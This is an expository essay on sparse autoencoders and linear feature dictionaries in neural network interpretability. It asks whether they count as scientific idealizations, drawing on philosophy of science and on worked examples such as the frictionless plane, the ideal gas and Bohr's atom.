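# Linear Sparse Features as Scientific Idealizations of Neural Network Activations

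## Linear sparse features and the assumptions behind them

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs are good. The language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks. They read text in short pieces and pass each piece through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each position in the text. An activation with 512 entries can be treated as a point, or an arrow from the origin, in a 512-dimensional space.

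Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how these inner quantities produce the output. Reading the entries one at a time mostly fails, even though in many layers each entry is the output of one unit, or neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Much of the field has therefore moved from single neurons to directions in activation space, and describes each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a long learned list.

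The sparse linear description of neural network activations is inexact, and its users know it. Physicists deliberately use many inexact descriptions, such as the ideal gas and the frictionless plane, and philosophers of science call a deliberate misdescription of this sort an idealization. Whether the sparse linear description is also an idealization depends on exactly what its users are claiming.

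### An activation as a short sum

In symbols, the description is

x = b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ + r

Here x is the activation and b is a fixed offset, the same for every input. Each dᵢ is a direction, given as a vector of length one, and aᵢ is a number, zero or positive, for how strongly that direction is present. The residual r is whatever the sum doesn't capture. The description is linear because it is a weighted sum, and sparse because nearly all the aᵢ are zero for any one input. Only the step from the values of the features to the activation is linear. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a feature such as "this text is sarcastic" is almost certainly a complicated nonlinear function of the input.

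The full set of directions is called the dictionary. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken's team built dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 directions, and did most of their detailed work on one with 4,096. They called the entries "features". Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that many researchers now prefer "latent" for a unit of the dictionary, because "feature" already has several other meanings. The distinction is useful because it is an open question in each case whether the latent a researcher has trained matches a feature the network is supposed to represent. Bricken and colleagues asked whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They left the question open, though they thought the recurrence of similar features in different networks pointed toward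 networks really being composed of them.

### How a dictionary comes about

Nobody knows the directions in advance. The usual way to find them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network with two parts. Its encoder turns an activation into latent values:

a = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

where W is a table of learned weights, c is a learned list of thresholds, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Its decoder turns the latent values back into an approximate activation, x̂ = b + a₁d₁ + … + aₙdₙ. Training adjusts both parts to make the following loss small, averaged over a great many activations (8 billion, for Bricken's team):

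‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

The first term is the squared length of the residual, and the second is a penalty on activity. The researcher chooses λ, which sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy.

The penalty sums the latents' values because the number of active latents, though a more direct measure of sparsity, can't guide training. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of the field, training works by small adjustments, and a small adjustment to an active latent almost never changes the count. An SAE could lower this sum without becoming sparser by shrinking every aᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to compensate, so researchers fix the length of the directions. Even then, the penalty pulls the latents' values below what would best reconstruct the activation, an effect known as shrinkage. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep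 only the k largest latents for each input, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

The encoder is also weaker than it could be, partly by design. Finding the exact best sparse sum for a given activation is computationally intractable, but good approximate algorithms exist. Bricken and colleagues did not use them, partly because of scale and partly because they worried that the algorithms were "too strong" and might extract structure from the activations that the network itself cannot access.

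Two numbers summarize the result. The first is L0, which *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines as the average number of active latents per input. The second is the fraction of variance explained. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a study of a network that plays the board game Othello, computes it as one minus the ratio of the residual's variance to the activation's variance, each summed over all entries of the activation. For Pythia-160M, a small open language model, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports dictionaries with about 32 active latents per input that explain between 84 and 96 percent of the variance, depending on the type of SAE.

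But variance weights each part of an activation by its size, and later layers may depend heavily on a small part. Researchers therefore also replace the true activation with its reconstruction and measure how much worse the network predicts text. The score, called "loss recovered," is 100 percent if the predictions are as good as before, and 0 percent if they are as bad as when the activation is replaced by zeros.

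### Why there are more directions than dimensions

A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. Dictionaries hold far more directions than that because of a conjecture called superposition, which says that a network represents more features than its layer has dimensions. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues set out to demonstrate this existing idea. They trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features, of unequal importance, into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network represented only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network represented four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

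Representing more features than there are dimensions causes interference. Feature directions that are not perpendicular overlap, so a strong feature also registers as weak activity in its neighbors. If features are rare, two neighbors seldom occur together, and a ReLU can remove the weak activity. High-dimensional spaces can hold many more features with little interference, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. This led to the bolder suggestion that real networks are noisy simulations of much larger, sparser networks in which every feature has its own neuron and there is no interference. Elhage et al. wrote that it was "very unclear" what carries over from toy models to real networks.

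Barez and colleagues still classify superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and they warn that polysemantic neurons do not establish it. Bricken and colleagues show why with a calculation for one neuron that either fires or does not, and four mutually exclusive features that each predict a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is about 0.7, so training favors the polysemantic neuron even without superposition. The size of a dictionary is not a count of the network's features either, because the researcher sets that size before training the dictionary.

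### Three directions in a plane

A small example that can be worked by hand has three directions of length one, 120 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The offset b is zero. The encoder computes how far the activation extends along each direction and replaces negative results with zero.

Suppose the network produces x = (1, 0.2). The measurements are 1 along d₁, −0.33 along d₂ and −0.67 along d₃. Only the first is kept, so one latent is active. The reconstruction is (1, 0) and the residual is (0, 0.2). The squared length of the residual is 0.04, about 4 percent of the activation's 1.04.

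A second latent would remove the residual entirely, because 1.115 d₁ + 0.231 d₂ = (1, 0.2). Whether training favors using it depends on the penalty. With λ = 0.4, the exact two-latent description has a loss of 0.54, all of it from the penalty. The one-latent description has a loss of 0.44, with 0.04 from squared error and 0.40 from the penalty. Reducing that latent's activation to 0.8 raises the squared error to 0.08 but lowers the penalty to 0.32. The total is then 0.40, the minimum for this dictionary. The residual is now (0.2, 0.2), and half of its squared length comes from shrinkage rather than from a gap in the dictionary.

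Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use the same three directions to show when recovery works. In their example, the network's true features lie along d₁, d₂ and d₃, and there is no penalty. If one feature is active, the encoder recovers it exactly, at any strength. If the first two are active at strength 1, their sum is (0.5, 0.87) and the encoder assigns each a strength of 0.5. If all three are equally active, they cancel and the activation is (0, 0), the same as when none is active, so no decoder of any kind can distinguish the two cases. The residual is then zero even though the description misses all three active features. A small residual is evidence that the sum fits the activation, but weaker evidence that the latents in the sum are the network's features.

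### Transcoders

An SAE describes the state of a network at one place but not the step that produced that state. To address this, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used the transcoder, which has the same encoder, decoder and penalty as an SAE but learns to predict a layer's output from its input. These layers are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks of a language model that transform each position separately. The transcoder stands in for such a block with a wider one in which few units are active at a time. On models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion weights, they found transcoders at least as good as SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

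An SAE is trained to reconstruct an activation, so its residual is the part of the activation it leaves undescribed, while a transcoder is trained to reproduce a layer's output, so its residual is the part of that output it gets wrong. Even a transcoder with a residual of zero might compute the output differently from the layer.

### The weak and the strong hypothesis

All of this assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which in its 2022 form holds that neural networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and found that the phrase does not mean the same thing in all of them. The most useful distinction, which they take from a 2024 essay by Smith, is between the strong hypothesis that all the features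 a network uses are linear directions and the weak hypothesis that some are.

Researchers now hold the weak version of the hypothesis. Several networks represent particular features in other shapes, such as a circle for the days of the week. Barez and colleagues conclude in their review that the hypothesis is best seen as "a useful approximation that holds in some settings".

But the weak version is nearly impossible to refute, a defect that Lee and colleagues stress. If a feature turns out not to be a direction, a defender can always reply that the claim covered only some features, and not this one. Lee and colleagues propose making the claim about one case at a time. For a given model, location in the model, feature, set of inputs and error tolerance, the feature is linearly represented if some linear readout predicts it within that tolerance. The result can depend on which feature is chosen.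 In an Othello-playing network, linear readouts of whether a square holds a black or a white piece were only 62 to 75 percent accurate, while readouts of "mine" versus "yours" reached 99 percent. A successful readout shows only that the information is present, and testing whether the network uses it requires an intervention.

The sum at the start of this section has no term for a feature that is not a direction, so any such feature must either be split across several latents or end up in the residual. Barez and colleagues accordingly present this additive decomposition as a consequence of the *strong* hypothesis. A researcher can therefore believe the weak hypothesis, as most do, and still work every day with a tool modeled on the strong one.

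### Five simplifying assumptions

An SAE returns a sparse sum of fixed directions whatever the network is like, because it can't produce any other form of output. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) makes the related point that the assumptions of dictionary learning filter everything researchers observe through it. Five of these assumptions matter most.

1. Each feature is one-dimensional. A latent has one arrow and one number. This goes beyond linearity: as *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) observes, a feature could occupy a plane or a larger flat subspace and still count as linear. The evidence from circles is also in dispute, since *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) found that ordered circles can emerge when a network compresses features that are one-dimensional.

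2. Contributions add. The presence of one feature does not change what another contributes. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, tested this on an image-recognition network by adding its representation of an elephant to its representation of a pink ball. The sum came close to the representation of a picture with both, and a photographed dog and cat gave a similar result. Ten further examples supported the pattern, which is encouraging but thin support for a rule that the equation applies to every activation.

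3. Few features are active at once. The penalty, or the choice of k, enforces this on the latents, so an L0 of 32 is largely a setting and not a discovery about the network. Sparsity also serves as a proxy for interpretability, and Sharkey and colleagues argue that the proxy breaks down when training pushes on it hard enough.

4. The dictionary is the same in every context. The values aᵢ vary with the input and the directions dᵢ never do. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists the properties that a linear direction would ideally have and calls them "idealized", because in practice directions can drift across layers or languages.

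5. The residual does not matter. Researchers inspect and name the latents, and r usually goes without a name. If it were faint random noise, that would be harmless. The measurements that Sharkey and colleagues collect suggest otherwise. Reconstructions from SAEs cut the performance of GPT-2 small, an early language model, by 10 percent when the SAEs were trained on data for the specific task, and by 40 percent when they were trained on the full range of text. With a dictionary of 16 million latents spliced into the much larger GPT-4, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of its computing power.

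## What an idealization is and whether a feature dictionary is one

The assumptions behind the sparse linear description are inexact at best, and some are false for particular networks. But a false description is not necessarily an idealization. Someone who misreads a thermometer reports a false temperature, but is not idealizing it as a physicist idealizes a surface by treating it as frictionless.

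### Deliberate falsehood

An idealization is a deliberate misdescription of a system that serves some scientific purpose. *Three Kinds of Idealization* (Weisberg, 2007) describes it as "the intentional introduction of distortion into scientific theories". *Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions* (Mäki, 2019) distinguishes idealizations from errors, lies and hypotheses. People who make an error believe the false statement. Liars know it is false and want others to believe it. People who propose a hypothesis do not yet know whether it is true, and will drop it if it turns out to be false. A physicist who sets friction to zero knows from the start that there is friction and expects the audience to know it too, so if the physicist later drops the assumption, it will not be because it was discovered to be false.

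Mäki adds that an idealization involves some kind of perfection, usually an extreme value such as zero or infinity, though he allows a broader usage that covers other deliberate distortions. Under the narrower usage, "the residual is zero" is an idealization, but "exactly 32 features are active" is only a simplification.

Abstraction, unlike idealization, leaves something out of a description without saying anything false. Ladyman's survey *Idealization* illustrates the difference with two cases from the philosopher Ernan McMullin. Astronomers who treat the sun as at rest misdescribe it, because the planets pull on it and it moves. If they also leave out what the sun is made of, they misdescribe nothing, because its composition is irrelevant to its gravitational effect on the planets. McMullin, however, counted both cases as idealization, and Nancy Cartwright uses "abstraction" for a more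 drastic step that includes removing interfering causes.

A researcher who reports only that a certain latent is active at a certain word is abstracting, not saying anything false. The full equation for an activation is not false either, because the residual r makes its two sides equal by definition. The researcher can introduce a falsehood by dropping r, or by claiming that the directions in the sum are the variables the network computes with when they are not.

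### A slope and a gas

A block slides down a slope that makes an angle θ with the ground. Gravity accelerates it by g sin θ, with g = 9.81 m/s², and friction takes away μg cos θ, where μ is the friction coefficient. The acceleration is therefore

a = g(sin θ − μ cos θ)

On a frictionless plane, μ is zero and a block's acceleration is g sin θ. Suppose the real surface has μ = 0.02. On a 30-degree slope, the frictionless formula gives 4.91 m/s², which is 3.6 percent above the true value of 4.74. On a 2-degree slope, it gives 0.34 m/s², more than double the true value of 0.15. On a 1-degree slope, it gives 0.17 m/s², but a real block set down at rest does not move.

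Friction reduces acceleration by about the same amount on both slopes, 0.17 m/s² at 30 degrees and 0.20 m/s² at 2 degrees. But gravity's pull along the slope is weaker at 2 degrees, so the accuracy of the frictionless model depends on the angle. Ladyman points out that a physicist can make the model more accurate by putting a friction coefficient back in.

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure P, volume V and absolute temperature T to the amount of gas n, in moles, with R a constant. It would hold exactly for a gas whose molecules took up no space and did not attract one another. Chemists measure a real gas's departure from it by the compressibility factor Z = PV/nRT, which is 1 for an ideal gas. At low pressure a single correction is enough:

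Z ≈ 1 + BP/RT

B is the second virial coefficient, a number that depends on the gas and the temperature. In *A Burnett Apparatus for the Accurate Determination of Gas Compressibility Factors*, Waxman and Hastings (1971) obtained it for carbon dioxide at 50 °C by letting the gas expand in steps from one chamber into a second and measuring the pressure each time. Their value was −102.2 ± 0.2 cm³ per mole.

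For one mole, the corrected formula rearranges to V = RT/P + B, so the real gas takes up about 102 cm³ less than the ideal one. That difference is 0.4 percent of the ideal volume of 26,868 cm³ at 1 bar (roughly atmospheric pressure), 3.8 percent of the ideal 2,687 cm³ at 10 bar, and about 11 percent of the ideal volume at 30 bar.

At higher pressures the correction fails too. Waxman and Hastings measured Z for argon at 25 °C as 0.9938 at 10 bar, 0.9536 at 101 bar and 0.9520 at 203 bar. Z barely changed over the last 100 bar, whereas it would have fallen to about 0.88 at 203 bar if the deviation had kept growing in proportion to pressure. Attraction between the atoms makes the gas more compact than an ideal one, but the space the atoms occupy makes it less compact, and this second effect increasingly offsets the first as the gas gets denser.

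Chemists know how large the ideal gas law's error is under given conditions. An earlier measurement of the second virial coefficient for carbon dioxide gave −100.7, which Waxman and Hastings regarded as substantial disagreement, but at 10 bar the difference changes the compressibility factor by only 0.0006. Users of feature dictionaries don't know the error this well. L0 and the fraction of variance explained are averages over the text the researchers tested, and nobody can calculate from them how large the residual will be on a different kind of text.

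### Approximations and second systems

Approximations, like idealizations, are deliberately inexact. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, distinguishes the two by what they refer to. An approximation is an inexact description of the target system, whereas an idealization is another system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties inexactly describe the target.

Norton's example is a body of unit mass falling from rest through a medium that resists it weakly. With a friction coefficient k, its speed after time t is

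v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

If k is small, the first term, gt, is nearly right early in the fall. For k = 0.01 per second, it is 0.5 percent too high after one second and 5 percent too high after ten. Describing the body's speed as gt is therefore an approximation. A physicist can also introduce a second body that falls in a vacuum, where its speed is exactly gt. Norton calls this step promoting the approximation to an idealization. In the reverse step, demotion, the physicist discards the second body and keeps the formula.

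Unlike demotion, promotion can fail. The size of a bacterial colony approximately follows an exponential law, and the fractional error shrinks as the colony grows. But an infinite colony cannot serve as the idealization, because for it the law reduces to "infinity = infinity". In other cases a limiting system exists but has the wrong properties. When a sphere of radius 1 stretches in one direction into an ever longer ellipsoid, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. Its shape approaches an infinite cylinder, for which the ratio is 2. The cylinder is therefore a poor idealization of long ellipsoids, even though 2.36 closely approximates their ratio.

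Norton does not discuss neural networks, but his distinction can be used to classify the objects that interpretability researchers build. A reconstructed activation is an approximation because it is a list of 512 numbers close to the 512 that the network computed. A replacement model, in which transcoders take the place of some of the network's parts, is a second system that processes text and produces its own predictions. A network with reconstructions spliced into it is also a second system. Strictly speaking, the weakened predictions of GPT-4 with a dictionary in place are therefore the predictions of a hybrid system.

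A second system can be a good idealization in one respect and a bad one in another. In Norton's example, a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block when we study how blocks stack, but not when we study whether they float. Similarly, a replacement model can match the original network's predictions but compute them differently.

The sparse sum might also be promoted to an idealization, with the larger, interference-free network that Elhage and colleagues suggested a real network simulates as the idealized system. The sum would describe that network exactly, just as gt describes the body's speed in the vacuum. However, a small residual does not show that the promotion succeeds. Suppose a researcher gives a dictionary one direction for every activation in the training data and keeps only the largest latent each time. The dictionary then reconstructs those activations with an L0 of 1 and a residual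 of zero, but the system it describes is a lookup table, which does not combine the same features in different inputs as the larger network would.

### Linearity as a hypothesis

Under Mäki's definition, a hypothesis is not an idealization, and the linear representation hypothesis is, at least by name, a hypothesis. Its strong form, which covers all of a network's features, could be literally true. If it is false, anyone who believes it is mistaken and can't defend the belief afterward by calling it an idealization like the frictionless plane.

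That is correct about the believers, but the same equation can be a hypothesis for one person and an idealization for another. Kepler's elliptical orbits fitted the best data of his day, but as Ladyman notes, exact ellipses are impossible because the planets pull on the sun and on each other. An astronomer who knows this and still calculates with an ellipse is idealizing. Interpretability researchers who hold only the weak hypothesis and still use SAEs are doing much the same thing.

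The five assumptions listed earlier also differ in status. The assumptions that a network uses exactly 32 features at every position and that the residual is zero are deliberate falsehoods, since nobody believes them. The assumption that contributions add is closer to an open hypothesis, with some support from Klindt and colleagues. One-dimensionality lies in between, because researchers still disagree about the circular representations. A dictionary therefore combines idealizations with hypotheses that may turn out to be true.

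This answer is risky because if researchers may relabel any assumption as an idealization once evidence contradicts it, no evidence can count against it. Lee and colleagues found the same defect in the weak hypothesis. We can avoid this problem by following Mäki's treatment of idealizations and asking what someone who uses one is claiming. Economists who assume that a country has no exports or imports may just mean that trade is too small to matter for their purpose, or that the model applies only to countries where it is. They may mean that the assumption makes the mathematics manageable, or that a later version of the model will drop it. Any of these claims can be true even though the assumption is false.

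A researcher who ignores the residual can make the same four claims, and each needs different evidence. For the GPT-4 dictionary, the claim that the residual is too small to matter is false if the purpose requires preserving the model's predictions, but ignoring the residual could still make the analysis manageable.

### Idealizing a system whose every number is available

Another objection is that a deliberately inexact description of a neural network may be pointless, because its developers already have an exact one. Physicists can't follow the individual motions of the molecules in a gas, because there are too many. But a neural network is itself a mathematical model, and its developers can look up every weight and activation.

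Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, gives grounds for thinking that idealization can be useful even when the parts of a system aren't hidden. The programmers of a deep network know how its units work, how the units connect and which training method set the weights. In a sense they still don't know why the network does what it does, or why it is reliable. Some networks have hundreds of billions of connections, and it is often unclear what any one unit contributes. Mäki's general reasons for idealizing also apply to systems whose parts are visible. The world is complex, human minds are limited and people want to know different things about the same system.

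Access to the activations gives interpretability researchers an advantage, since they can compute a reconstruction's error exactly for any input. But they can't look up a list of the network's features, and even zero error does not guarantee that a dictionary has found them, as in the earlier case of three features that cancel.

Fleisher holds that methods for explaining AI systems produce idealized models of models. The method he examines in detail is LIME, which explains one decision at a time. Suppose a network labels a photograph as a cat. LIME makes many copies of the photograph with different regions obscured, runs the network on each copy and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. It then displays the regions that mattered most in the linear model. In one case, LIME showed that a classifier was distinguishing wolves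 from huskies by the snow in the picture.

Critics object that such explanations are mere rationalizations. Babic and colleagues, whom Fleisher quotes, call the result "ersatz understanding". Fleisher reconstructs their argument from three premises:

1. The explanation model does not compute the same function as the network.
2. It does not match the network's behavior perfectly.
3. A model with both of these defects probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.

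He grants the first two. An interpretable model that matched the network perfectly would make the network unnecessary. He rejects the third, because respected scientific models have both defects. For example, vampire bats feed hungry neighbors with regurgitated blood, and biologists explain how this could evolve by modeling it as a repeated game between two players in an infinite population that reproduces asexually. No real bat population fits that description, but the model shows how sharing benefits the sharer in the long run, partly because it leaves out the other things that affect a bat's offspring.

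The reply is right that the two defects do not rule out understanding, but it does not show that any particular method is sound. Fleisher requires an idealized model to fit the evidence and predict well, like any other scientific model, and he concedes that explanation methods often disagree about the same decision. He also notes that Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter made the same comparison to scientific models but took it as a reason to doubt most explanation methods.

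Fleisher proposes three signs that a misrepresentation is an idealization rather than a mere distortion: it makes the model simpler, it flags factors that make no difference by giving them an obviously false value such as zero, and it focuses attention on one causal pattern among many. He applies these signs to LIME. Feature dictionaries show them unevenly. For one input, a few dozen active latents are simpler than 512 polysemantic neurons, but the dictionary as a whole is not simple. The directions in the largest one that Bricken's team trained contain 67 million numbers.

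Flagging is a harder test for a feature dictionary to pass, because it depends on a competent user recognizing a zero as the modeler's way of marking a factor as irrelevant. In a dictionary, the zeros result from training, and a user can't tell from a zero alone whether the feature was absent or the encoder missed it.

Fleisher understands causal patterns in terms of intervention, which means changing one factor while holding the others fixed and seeing whether the outcome changes across a range of circumstances. LIME changes the network's inputs and records the resulting outputs. Someone who explains a network with a dictionary makes a claim about variables inside it, so the corresponding test is to change a latent's value and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

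### Three kinds of idealization

Scientists idealize for different reasons, and the reason affects whether they should eventually remove the distortion. *Hypothetical Pattern Idealization and Explanatory Models* (Rohwer and Rice, 2013) describes Weisberg's three kinds of idealization, which differ in the scientists' ultimate goal and justification. In Galilean idealization, which Weisberg takes from McMullin, scientists distort a system to make their calculations feasible. This justification lapses when better computers or mathematics make the distortion unnecessary. In minimalist idealization, which Michael Strevens has developed in detail, scientists model only the causal factors that make a difference to the phenomenon. The justification is that isolating these factors is the key to explaining the phenomenon, so there is no reason to remove the distortion later. In multiple-models idealization,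 which goes back to the biologist Richard Levins, scientists use several incompatible models of the same phenomenon and do not expect a single best one. They do this because goals such as precision and generality conflict, so no one model can fully achieve them all.

The same dictionary can be a different kind of idealization depending on why a researcher uses it. One researcher may use it as a stopgap until better methods arrive, and another may use it believing that it already contains everything that matters for some behavior.

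Rohwer and Rice argue that the classification needs a fourth kind, hypothetical pattern idealization. Their example is the Hawk-Dove game, in which biologists imagine an infinite, asexual population whose members meet at random and either fight or back down. The game shows that restraint in fighting could evolve through selection on individuals, but its users do not aim to represent the causes at work in any actual species. The tiny networks of Elhage and colleagues fit this description well, because they show how superposition could arise and are not meant to describe a particular language model. A dictionary trained on GPT-4's activations does not fit, because the people who trained it do mean to describe GPT-4.

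## Galilean idealization and whether the simplifications can be removed

A researcher who uses a feature dictionary as a stopgap expects later work to correct it. In 1985, Ernan McMullin called this sort of idealization "Galilean". He described scientists simplifying a problem until they can solve it, then gradually adding back what they left out. If adding it back succeeds, he argued, that is evidence that the simple model was roughly true. Researchers have been enlarging dictionaries for several years and have measured how far this kind of correction gets.

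### Adding back what the model left out

McMullin distinguished causal idealization, which simplifies the physical situation, from construct idealization, which simplifies the model of it. Polishing a ramp to reduce friction is causal idealization, and writing equations for a frictionless ramp is construct idealization. A feature dictionary is a construct idealization, because training one doesn't change the network.

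Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, go through one of McMullin's examples in detail, Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom. In Bohr's model, an electron circles a fixed nucleus, as if the nucleus had infinite mass. The electron gives off no radiation, and the model ignores relativity. Physicists knew from the start that these assumptions were not strictly accurate. Bohr still used the model to calculate the Rydberg constant, which sets the scale of the wavelengths in hydrogen's spectrum, and his value agreed with measurement to three figures.

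One correction is simple enough to follow in full. If the nucleus can move, the constant falls by a factor of 1 + m/M, where m is the mass of the electron and M the mass of the nucleus. M is about 1,836 times m for hydrogen and 7,294 times m for helium. A helium atom that has lost one electron resembles a hydrogen atom with twice the nuclear charge, so with fixed nuclei its constant would be exactly 4 times hydrogen's. With moving nuclei the ratio is

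4 × (1 + 1/1836) / (1 + 1/7294) ≈ 4.0016

The spectroscopist Alfred Fowler had measured 4.0016 and raised the discrepancy as an objection to Bohr's model. Arnold Sommerfeld later added relativity to the model, and the extended theory predicted the fine structure of the spectrum, in which lines that look single are groups of very close lines.

Bohr couldn't tune the masses to fit the spectrum, because other experiments had already determined them. If a hydrogen atom were nothing like a light charge bound to a heavy one, there would be no reason for using the heavy charge's true mass to improve the answer. McMullin concluded that this way of correcting a model works "only if the original model idealizes the real structure of the object". He made a similar argument about models that leave part of the object unspecified, such as Ernest Rutherford's model of the atom. If later research keeps filling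 in the gaps successfully, the original model probably fitted the object fairly well.

Bakshi (2022), in *Close Idealizations Of The Galilean Kind*, calls the argument about corrections "a cheap way out". The argument does need a restriction, because extra terms often improve a fit whether or not the model is true. A polynomial with enough terms can follow any smooth curve. Corrections count as evidence only when scientists derive them from knowledge of what they left out, not from the data they are trying to fit.

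Even good corrections support only part of a model. Electrons do not travel in definite orbits, and by the mid-1920s the extended theory had built up discrepancies that no refinement removed. Luo and Chua note that these discrepancies were a major reason physicists gave up the theory, even before Schrödinger's was available to replace it. Physicists kept the idea that the atom has discrete energy levels.

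### What a correction has to achieve

Some critics take de-idealization to mean returning to a complete description of the system, and object that nobody has one. Others, such as Knuuttila and Morgan, point out that scientists usually start with a simple model and add detail. They rarely start from the full situation and simplify it, so they have no list of simplifications to reverse.

A neural network does have a complete description, and researchers can make the sparse sum exact by adding back the residual r, as they do when they put error nodes into an attribution graph. But r is another list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and researchers can't tell which of the assumptions was wrong by adding it back.

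Luo and Chua agree that full de-idealization is unattainable in physics, but argue that scientists don't need it. On their account, a model is partly justified if scientists can show that it is close enough, for their purpose, to something they have independent reason to think is more realistic, which may itself contain idealizations. They describe three kinds of procedure for showing this.

Intra-model de-idealization varies a parameter within one family of models. The van der Waals equation adds two constants to the ideal gas law:

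(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

Here a represents the attraction between molecules and b the space they take up. As both go to zero, the equation turns into the ideal gas law, which shows that the law is safe to use at low pressure and high temperature. The equation also gives the second virial coefficient, B = b − a/RT. With a and b calculated from carbon dioxide's critical point, B at 50 °C is about −93 cm³ per mole. The measured value is a little below −100. Two physically meaningful constants therefore account for about nine-tenths of the gas's departure from the ideal law at low pressure, even though the equation still treats molecules as featureless hard spheres.

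Inter-model de-idealization means checking whether a result also holds in a different family of models. The earliest models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and physicists long suspected that this assumption produced the singularities in them. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking later proved that singularities arise under general conditions that do not require such symmetry. Luo and Chua also allow comparisons with another domain. For example, electromagnetic waves carry energy, and their detailed physical similarities to gravitational waves support the claim that gravitational waves do too.

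Measurement de-idealization compares successive versions of a model with a growing body of measurements. Luo and Chua want the gap between prediction and measurement to shrink as scientists refine the model, and to stay predictable across different experiments. They also want scientists to study the pattern in the remaining gap. For example, a first calculation from Newton's law of gravitation gave only about half the observed rate at which the Moon's elliptical orbit slowly turns, which raised doubts about the law. Alexis Clairaut then carried the calculation one order further, and the additional terms accounted for the missing half without any change to the law.

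### Larger dictionaries

The most obvious parameter to vary in a feature dictionary is its size. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that reconstruction error falls smoothly as the number of latents grows, following a power law, so each doubling of the dictionary cuts the error by the same fraction. If the exponent is 0.5, halving the error takes four times as many latents. If it is 0.1, it takes about a thousand times as many.

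Their largest dictionary left GPT-4 predicting text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. They could express the damage this way because a language model's prediction loss falls predictably as the computing power used to train it grows, so each value of the loss corresponds to an amount of computing power. This measure is harsher than "loss recovered", which uses the loss after replacing activations with zeros as its baseline. Zeros ruin the predictions so thoroughly that even a poor dictionary scores well.

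Reducing the error by adding latents differs from correcting the ideal gas law with the van der Waals equation. The van der Waals constants a and b represent properties of molecules, and chemists can obtain them without fitting the measurements they want to predict. The number of latents, which the researcher chooses, represents nothing in the network, and training fits all the new directions to the same kind of activations used to measure the error. Under the restriction on McMullin's argument, this kind of better fit is weak evidence that the original description was roughly true.

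The case for larger dictionaries is stronger if the new latents match features that the smaller dictionary missed, and there is some evidence that they do. Researchers at Google DeepMind report that larger SAEs capture concepts that smaller ones left in the reconstruction error. Work on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, found that dictionaries acquire concepts roughly in order of how often they occur in the data. Rare concepts would then be missing from a small dictionary and present in a large one, so enlarging the dictionary would add back real features.

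### Two parts of the residual

If missing features were the whole problem, a linear map should be able to approximately predict the residual from the activation. In the earlier example, a single latent rebuilt the activation (1, 0.2) as (1, 0), leaving a residual of (0, 0.2). If the network has a feature along the vertical axis that the dictionary lacks, we can predict the residual by keeping the activation's second entry and setting the first to zero. This rule is a linear map, and a linear map can also approximately predict the residual left by many missing features at once, as long as their directions do not overlap too much with those of the other features.

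Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, used this idea to split the residual. They fitted the linear map that best predicts an SAE's residual from the activation, then called the map's output the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error. The map predicted about half of the residual. They could predict the residual's size much better than its direction. A linear readout of the activation accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation in size.

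At about the same sparsity, larger dictionaries had a smaller linear error, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. One would expect this if the linear error consists largely of features that a larger dictionary can learn. They tested that interpretation on an SAE with about 16,000 latents, about 60 active at a time, from layer 20 of one of Google's Gemma models. The size of the nonlinear error was harder to predict from the activation than the size of other parts of the residual, which suggests that it contains fewer unlearned features. They then trained a new SAE on each error. The one trained on the nonlinear error reconstructed its data less well than the one trained on the linear error, and its latents were harder to interpret.

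Like the pattern in the Moon's motion, the split indicates which assumption to revise. The remedy for the linear part of the error is more latents. The nonlinear part seems to need a different change, and the experiments do not settle which one. One possible cause is a weak encoder, since an SAE does not search for the best sparse sum. Engels and colleagues tried a stronger search procedure at the same sparsity, but it reduced the nonlinear error only very slightly. Adding information from the SAE of an earlier layer reduced it more. Another possible cause is features that are not single directions.

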